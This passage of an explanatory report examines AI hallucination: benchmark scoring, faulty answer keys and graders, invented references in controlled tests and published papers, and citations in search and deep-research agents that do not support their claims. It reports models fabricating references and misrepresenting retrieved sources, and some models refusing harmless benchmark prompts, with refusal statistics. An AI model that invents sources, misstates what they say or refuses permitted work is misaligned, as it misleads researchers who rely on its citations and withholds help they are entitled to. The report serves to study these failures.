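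The strictest score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it tries each of the four prompts four times. If it got a prompt right in $k$ of the six attempts, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all right is

$$\binom{k}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

For a model that made one error in six attempts, this is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four prompts, so one error on one prompt reduces that score by two thirds.

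| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Even the weakest models almost always got at least one of the 16 tries right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 tries right only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the time. It did much better because its errors cluster on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. Asking again can reveal an error only on prompts the model sometimes gets right.

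The exam provides little information about factual recall. About 73% of the wrong answers are visual mistakes, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The most relevant part is a set of 12 prompts that test whether a model notices that something never happened or doesn't exist. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed.

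People got the original prompts right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model from spring or summer 2026 had failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

Effort settings changed the results a great deal here too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got whole families right 35.3% of the time at low effort and 67.6% at the highest. A published score may therefore come from a slower and more expensive setting than the one a student is using.

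### Errors in questions, answer keys and grading

Even simple questions with one right answer are hard to write. Kelly and colleagues dropped every prompt family whose original version people found difficult, which left 251. A quality check then removed 115 of these, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 2 in every 100 answers in the key are wrong, and a model answers both of those questions correctly. That would explain 2 of GPT-5's 49 errors per 100 questions in November 2025, but 2 of Fable 5.2's 12, or a sixth of its apparent errors. Google DeepMind built SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, for this reason.

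Automated graders add their own errors. Jackson and colleagues picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders more than the other models they tried. When Artificial Analysis moved to newer graders in August 2026, scores on the affected tests rose slightly, though no model had changed. In Humanity's First Exam, a second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right or at least defensible. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it would have missed any errors among them.

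Another worry is contamination, where a model has memorised the test's questions and answers during training. Both teams keep most of their questions private to prevent this. Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample, and when v1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. That doesn't prove much yet, because models had had no chance to train on the new public sample, but it provides a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

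A short-answer test with a perfect answer key would still leave out most of what researchers do with an assistant. The answers in AA-Omniscience are names, dates or numbers, so it can't detect the false details a model adds to a long biography. It also doesn't allow web search, which many assistants now use by default. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite is broader, with separate tests of answers from memory, web search, images and a supplied document. HalluHard tests longer conversations in which the model has to cite its sources.

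### Refusals inside the scores

None of these scores isolates the effect of safety tuning. AA-Omniscience has no separate grading category for refusals, so a reply that declines a harmless virology question counts as not attempted, just like "I don't know". Readers can therefore mistake a safety filter's refusals for honesty about what the model doesn't know.

Suppose a filter blocked 10 of every 100 questions put to Fable 5.2, with no substitute model to answer them, and that Fable would have got eight of them right, got one wrong and left one blank. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 71% and its net score from 67 to 60. Its hallucination rate would improve from 57% to 38%, although the filter would not change the model's knowledge or its tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis tested Fable with fallback on, so the published scores avoid this problem but can include an Opus model's answers.

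Humanity's First Exam counts refusals separately. Only Anthropic's models refused any of its harmless prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score for whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%. Fable 5.2 refused in 0.6% of attempts, which lowered its score by 2.5 points. Anthropic's safeguards did lower these scores, but refusals account for only a small part of the 29-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrong answers account for most of it.

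Those wrong answers can't be traced to safety tuning either, because the two companies' models differ in too many other ways. One difference is how they express doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedge when they are right, so we can't tell whether a hedge from Claude is a useful warning.

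## Invented references

Recalling a reference is harder than recalling a name or a date, because a reference combines several exact details that must all belong to one work. A model can get the topic and the leading author right and still cite a paper that doesn't exist. Chatbots have invented references since the early days of ChatGPT, and some of the fake references now appear in the published literature.

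### How a model composes a reference

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other text, piece by piece. It picks a likely author for the topic, then a likely title for that author, then a journal and a year that fit the title. The probability of the whole reference is a product,

$$P(\text{reference}) = P(\text{author}) \cdot P(\text{title} \mid \text{author}) \cdot P(\text{journal} \mid \text{author, title}) \cdots$$

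where every factor also depends on the question.

Training text repeats a famous paper's details together so often that each one nearly determines the next, but for an obscure paper, several continuations are about equally likely. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of five details right, it gets all five right only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time. One wrong detail also tends to produce others, since a model that starts with the wrong author will generate a title that fits that author.

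Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a fake reference that a model wrote for a 2025 experiment. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but a quick look reveals nothing odd because a specialist would expect every detail in the reference. Schleider has published on that subject, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page range is plausible, and the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article) begins like the journal's real ones.

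Some invented references have more generic details. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 conference paper that cites "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes other invented researchers who appear repeatedly, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

If models compose references this way, invented ones should vary between attempts, while well-known works should recur. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models the same requests. Titles given by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

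Invented references should also be more common where there is little training text. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

### Invented works, wrong details and misused identifiers

A faulty reference can go wrong in three ways, which can also occur together:

- **Invented work.** No publication has the title, as with the Schleider example.
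- **Real work, wrong details.** The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dental journal had cited a preprint of his (a paper posted before peer review). The title was slightly off, and the reference said that *Nature* had published it.
- **Real identifier, wrong work.** The DOI opens a genuine article, but not the one that the reference describes.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* that 35 of the 176 references GPT-4o gave them were to invented works. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of those 35, and 21 of the DOIs opened an unrelated article, so someone who only checked that the links worked would have accepted most of the invented references. Of the 141 references to real works, 64 contained at least one error, most often in the DOI.

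Some studies count real works with wrong details as hallucinated, which can raise the hallucination rate a lot. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. 42% of the references failed, but more than half of those scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for 75 references in that band and confirmed 71 as real. If the whole band counts as real, the overall rate falls from 42% to 17%, and the rate for the worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 57% to 23%.

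### Rates in controlled tests

The best-known figures come from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test in June 2025, asking GPT-4o to write six reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments. Each percentage is based on a few dozen references.

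*GhostCite* is a much larger study. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science and obtained about 332,000 usable references. Half were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers point out that people usually need references for a particular argument, so these rates are a baseline for comparing models rather than an estimate of how often users get invalid references.

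| Study | Task | Models | Invented or unmatched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | Short literature reviews, 42 topics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | Six literature reviews | GPT-4o | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reference lists, 40 areas of computer science | 13 models from 2024 and 2025 | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | References in four fields | 10 models, mostly small or cheap | 11% to 57% (9% to 24% with looser matching) |

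The models, subjects and matching rules all differ, so the table can't show a trend over time. Naser's comparison of two OpenAI models is more informative because both got the same prompts. GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824 references, of which 45% failed the strict match. The newer GPT-5-mini gave 3,555, of which 11% failed, so it supplied about a quarter fewer confirmed references and almost 90% fewer failed ones. GPT-5-mini also left most of the SimpleQA questions blank, so some of this improvement may come from declining to answer more often.

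Newer models are not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5 under both matching rules.

### Newer models and search tools

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models, which included sending the 2023 prompts to recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the problem may remain even though the finding has "expired".

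The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to a leading model in late 2026, although articles still quote it.

Search tools greatly reduce reference errors in some tests. On research questions in HalluHard, the benchmark of longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% from memory and 7% with web search, according to The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 6.4% with search. But in *GhostCite*, turning on search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect.

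One possible reason for the difference is that a model with a search tool may not copy its references from the results. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still invent or corrupt details when it processes the results.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, studied the web addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited. They tried each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale. If it had none, they classed the address as invented. (Some of those may be real pages that the archive never saved.)

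Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses were invented. The highest rate, 13.3%, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%. A long report with many links is therefore not necessarily more reliable, and the rate depends heavily on how a company builds its product.

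Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test their own links and replace the bad ones, which nearly eliminated dead links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

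Dedicated academic search tools go further and don't let the model write the references. Tay, who heads data services at a Singapore university library, describes a typical design. The system retrieves real papers and labels them R1, R2 and so on. The model then drafts an answer that cites them only by label. An ordinary program checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper and sends the draft back if one doesn't. The program also fills in the references from the database, so the model can't invent a title.

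Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with incomplete or slightly wrong records. The test was small and informal, but two earlier studies of similar tools also found few or no invented references. These tools can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

### Safety tuning and the demand for references

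None of these experiments isolates safety tuning as a cause. Nearly all tested assistants that had completed post-training, and none compared a model before and after it learned to refuse harmful requests. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that RLHF can make invention worse by penalizing "I don't know" and rewarding confident answers. That is plausible, but the claim is about training for approval, not safety tuning specifically, and it rests on earlier work rather than a comparison of training stages.

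In a Stanford course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invented 85.5% of its references on medical questions. Without the same test on the base model, we can't tell whether post-training raised or lowered that rate.

The experiments show that asking for sources matters. When Naser asked the ten models about the same topics without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that prompts cause the hallucination, but this goes too far, because a model that gives no references cannot invent any and may still get its facts wrong.

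Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a trade-off in 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims.

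Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, more systematically varied the conditions that references had to meet. They gave four models 144 research questions, without access to search, and asked for exactly five references each time. When they added a strict range of publication years, the share of references they could confirm fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still supplied five references per question, almost all dated within the requested range, but a model can meet both of those conditions without citing real papers.

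The date ranges all ended in 2025 and mostly covered recent work, which the models had less information about. The drop therefore reflects missing knowledge as well as a stricter instruction. Asking for more references did not always lower the share that could be confirmed. Claude Sonnet's share rose to 48% when it was asked for a survey with eight references.

These results are consistent with a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to answer "I can only find two references". If post-training causes this at all, it is a side effect of training for helpfulness. Training to refuse should, if anything, produce fewer references.

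### Two audits of the published literature

Laboratory rates don't show how many invented references get past an author's own checks. Two teams looked for them in published papers and preprints in 2026, and their totals are very different.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections. arXiv holds preprints mainly in the physical and computer sciences, bioRxiv mainly in biology, and SSRN mainly in the social sciences. PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles, of which the researchers sampled 10%. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed references to non-academic sources such as websites, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

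Many of the references that remained unmatched were real works cited with typing errors or published in obscure journals, so the researchers used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. For example, if 60 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2021 and 87 have none now, the estimate of invented references is the difference, 27 per 10,000, or 0.27%. Nobody can say which of the 87 are the invented ones.

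By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Projected over the full year, this comes to 146,932 invented references.

Topaz and colleagues reported the other audit in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared references that carried an identifier with the records for those identifiers. If the two did not match, they searched four databases for the title. They classed the reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained the title, and as an ordinary error if the title existed under another identifier.

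They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. The often-quoted 12-fold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
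|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, in four collections | 2.5 million, in PubMed Central's open-access set |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What they counted | Rise in unmatched titles since before ChatGPT | Individual references found in no database |
| Result | 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | 4,046 in the whole period |

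The larger total covers more kinds of paper, and its biggest part is scaled up from the PubMed Central sample. But the gap remains within biomedicine. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for PubMed Central, which is about 20 times higher.

Identifiers probably explain much of this difference. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could catch it only if the reference carried a false identifier or one that belonged to another paper. The audit did not check about 29 million of the 126 million references in its papers, and fakes are likely to be more common among those. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a count of well-confirmed cases. The larger figure is best read as an estimate of the total, though it could include some references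 that went unmatched for other reasons.

### False alarms and the question of who wrote them

Invented references are rare among published ones, so even an accurate checker mostly flags real works. Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million references in computer science papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and confirmed only 739 as invalid, including 136 real works with wrong details. The others were real publications or sources such as websites. *Nature*'s reporters, working with a company called Grounded AI, checked the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 whose references were genuine and 13 that they couldn't settle.

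Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate fabricated references from differences in formatting, such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 cases may be false alarms.

Chatbots were bad at checking references in 2025. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search turned on. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

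Checkers also miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, but an invented work can pass that test once enough authors have copied the reference. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as citations.

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. People made up or mangled references long before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites a conference talk, "Heimdallr", which does not appear in the conference's complete proceedings. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in journal indexing as other possible causes of the rise. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained a total of 15 fabricated references.

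The evidence that language models are behind the rise in invented references is strong but statistical. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. Usually only a paper's authors can say how a particular invented reference got there. A co-author of the dental paper that miscited Cabanac confirmed that a model had suggested the reference.

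Of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references, which suggests that most authors mixed a few bad suggestions into a mostly genuine list. Exceptions include a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

### How arXiv and journals have responded

arXiv, the largest preprint server, announced in 2026 that authors may lose the right to submit for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check text from a language model. Invented references count as such evidence. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. The policy, as Tay stresses, does not forbid AI tools but holds authors responsible for what they submit.

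Moderators reject a disproportionate share of papers with invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get through. The volume of submissions makes closer checking difficult. In October, arXiv began to limit the rate of submissions, which had doubled in two years (Gault, 2026). Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, describes the measure as a cap on what each person can submit.

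Journals have begun to screen reference lists before peer review. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. She bars the authors from resubmitting the work. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain fake references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. The organizers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had a company screen more than 700,000 references. The company flagged 9,000 references for manual checks, in around 1,000 manuscripts.

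It is unclear how well the screening works. Grounded AI's chief executive says the company's tool finds about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained. But their figure excludes any papers that journals rejected because of invented references.

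When fake references reach print, the remedy depends on how much of the work they undermine. The dental journal corrected its one bad reference. Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references and lost confidence in the rest of the text. Some editors also warn scholars who are credited with works they never wrote. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told Sarah Richardson, a professor, about a fake reference to her work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

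## Real sources that do not support the claim

A search tool prevents most invented references, but an assistant can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make. A reader who clicks the link finds a real article on the right subject, and discovers the problem only by reading it.

### From question to cited answer

A search-connected assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries. The search engine returns titles, web addresses and short extracts called snippets. The model picks pages to open, reads them, writes an answer and attaches citations. A deep research agent searches and reads many times before it writes.

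*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a loop with three possible actions: search, fetch a page, or stop. The fetched pages form a pool of evidence $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$, and the report is

$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $q$ is the user's request and $f_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. Nothing in the formula restricts the report to the evidence pool. The weights also hold what the model learned in training, and the model can draw on both.

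The process can go wrong as early as the query. If the student asks why the makers of Luxturna chose AAV9, a query in those words will tend to return pages about Zolgensma. The search may also miss the best source or rank it too low, and the model then favors some kinds of results over others. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that assistants tend to cite more popular sites.

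Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models they tested could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that can't open a paper has only a snippet or abstract, and may fill in the details of the study from memory.

Models sometimes add claims from memory even when they have read their sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that cited pages supported most of the claims that had any support. Some claims were supported only by search results that the assistant didn't cite. Other claims had no support in either, so they probably came from the model's training.

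The model can also attach a citation to a sentence that did not come from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by Van Dort and Heuss, who traced this inside one model and found that the decision to add a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A neat citation is therefore not evidence that the model used the source.

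*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models misrepresented sources much more often when they had the facts wrong. In one test, seven model configurations checked fact sheets that contained an outdated line, such as one that still placed the footballer Bernardo Silva at Manchester City after his move to Real Madrid. The citation for the outdated claim misrepresented its source in 53 of 91 cases (58%) when the model missed the error, compared with 7 of 485 (1.4%) when the model caught it. The researchers kept the retrieved evidence fixed, so failed searches can't explain the difference.

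Overall, about 10% of the citations were unfaithful, and nearly nine in ten of those came from cases where the model was wrong, which is when readers most need the citation.

In many deep research systems, several agents read pages and pass notes to an "orchestrator" that writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors in three open systems to the agent that introduced them. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator rather than content made up by the lower agents. The system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage.

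### Two measures of support

Suppose the assistant answers the student's question about Luxturna in five sentences, using three sources: the report of the main clinical trial, the US regulator's approval notice, and a paper about Zolgensma.

| Sentence | Cited source | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Luxturna treats a form of blindness caused by faults in the RPE65 gene. | Trial report; approval notice | Yes; yes |
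| It uses AAV2 to carry a working copy of the gene. | Trial report; Zolgensma paper | Yes; no |
| US regulators approved it in December 2017. | Trial report | No |
| In the trial, treated patients got better at finding their way through an obstacle course in dim light. | Trial report | Yes |
| The benefit lasts for life. | None | No source given |

The share of claims supported by their own citations is often called citation recall. In this example it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to is called citation precision or citation accuracy. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

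Citation accuracy and recall can differ much more than this. If the assistant's only citation had been the trial report for the fourth sentence, its accuracy would be 100% and its recall 20%. A company that reports only accuracy can improve its figure by having its assistant cite less.

Neither measure counts how many statements are true. The approval date is correct, but the trial report came out months before the approval and can't support it. The approval notice does support it, but the assistant cited that notice for a different sentence. Some audits therefore count a sentence as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it. By that rule, only the last sentence fails, and the unsupported share is 20%.

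A source can also support a claim but be unreliable, such as a clinic's advertisement cited as evidence that its treatment works. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticizes the usual tests for ignoring whether sources are reliable. It also cites user studies in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, even when the citations didn't support it.

### Audits of research agents

Current models still do poorly when the questions are hard. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave models unsolved biomedical research questions and checked first whether each cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim. The table covers only citations to real works. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted as judges, and the last column gives their estimates, GLM-5.1's first.

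| Model | Real citations | Support the claim | Partly support it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% or 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% or 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% or 64.9% |

Across the three models, a bit over a third of the real citations fully supported their claims, and almost half supported them only in part. The judges read only each paper's title and abstract, so the full text may fully support some of the claims rated as partly supported. GLM-5.1's results rest on 97 citations, and the 56.7% comes from GLM-5.1 judging its own work. Answers that cited the wrong paper were not detectably better or worse grounded in other respects than answers that didn't, so a reader can't spot a wrong citation by judging the reasoning around it.

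*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) audited 14 models as deep research agents and also found that their links nearly always worked and led to relevant pages, but every company's models scored lowest on whether those pages supported the facts. When the agents searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while their links looked as good as before. The researchers call this information overload and recommend reading fewer sources more thoroughly.

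Scores vary a good deal with the test. Rao and colleagues cite one set of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another set, drawn from requests people had made to Perplexity's research product, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public audit. It tested nine search and research products on 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 questions. The other 168 were slanted debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

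GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged every pair of statement and source. This gives two grids of zeros and ones, one showing which source each statement cites ($C$) and the other showing which sources support it ($S$). Citation accuracy is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}},$$

the number of citations that are also supporting pairs, divided by the number of citations. In the Luxturna example this is 4/6.

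| Product, August 2025 | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% or 40.3% | 80.1% |
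| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

GPT-5's deep research mode did far better than OpenAI's ordinary search, so a long research process can help. But its reports are also very long, typically with about 142 statements and 1.4 citations per statement, or nearly 200 citations in total. About 40 of those were wrong, and few people will check them all to find the errors.

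The length of a source list is a poor indicator of quality. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5's deep research mode but left two thirds of them uncited in the text. Three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources.

I would trust the ranking only roughly. The paper gives two different figures for Gemini's citation accuracy. GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which may be a copying error. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile, since more than half of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support. The automatic judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62).

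An answer can mislead even if all its citations are accurate. Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided if it gave no statement for one of the two sides, and every research product gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. The epidemiologist who asked for evidence that moderate drinking protects the heart faced the same problem, but these answers also have citations.

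### HalluHard

Most audits use single questions, but Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test conversations, in which an early mistake can carry over. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from well-known papers and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The researchers ask the tested model for a citation with every factual claim.

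A judge model checks the answers by picking out individual claims, searching for the cited source, and reading the full text, including PDFs. It checks separately whether the reference is right and whether the source contains the claimed content. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. The judge's verdicts on content matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two annotators.

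In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". Its reference to the SimpleQA paper was correct in every detail, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

To save money, the researchers ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects and checked five claims per answer. The table shows the share of claims judged to be hallucinations. For programming, it shows the share of answers with an error such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

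| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but Claude's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal answers got slightly worse.

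The test counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it, so the rates without search don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Citing the right document for every detail is hard for a model working from memory. The test is a good measure of how often a reader could confirm a claim from its citation.

On research questions, search nearly eliminated bad references, but the models still often cited sources that did not contain their claims. With search, this happened with 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. Of all the claims that failed, 88% of GPT-5.2's and 76% of Claude's had a correct reference, compared with only about half of Claude's without search. So when an assistant can search, someone who only checks that its references exist will miss most of the errors.

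Claude's advantage here may partly reflect the kinds of sources it cites. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference in support. An encyclopedia article is easy to open and states its facts plainly. A scholar would usually prefer the original paper, so GPT-5.2 could score lower even though it cites better sources.

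In the three subjects that required citations, later turns had more hallucinations than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, because the model's earlier text is part of its input for later answers. Starting a new conversation removes that text. More reasoning did not always reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, and fell to 25.7% at the highest.

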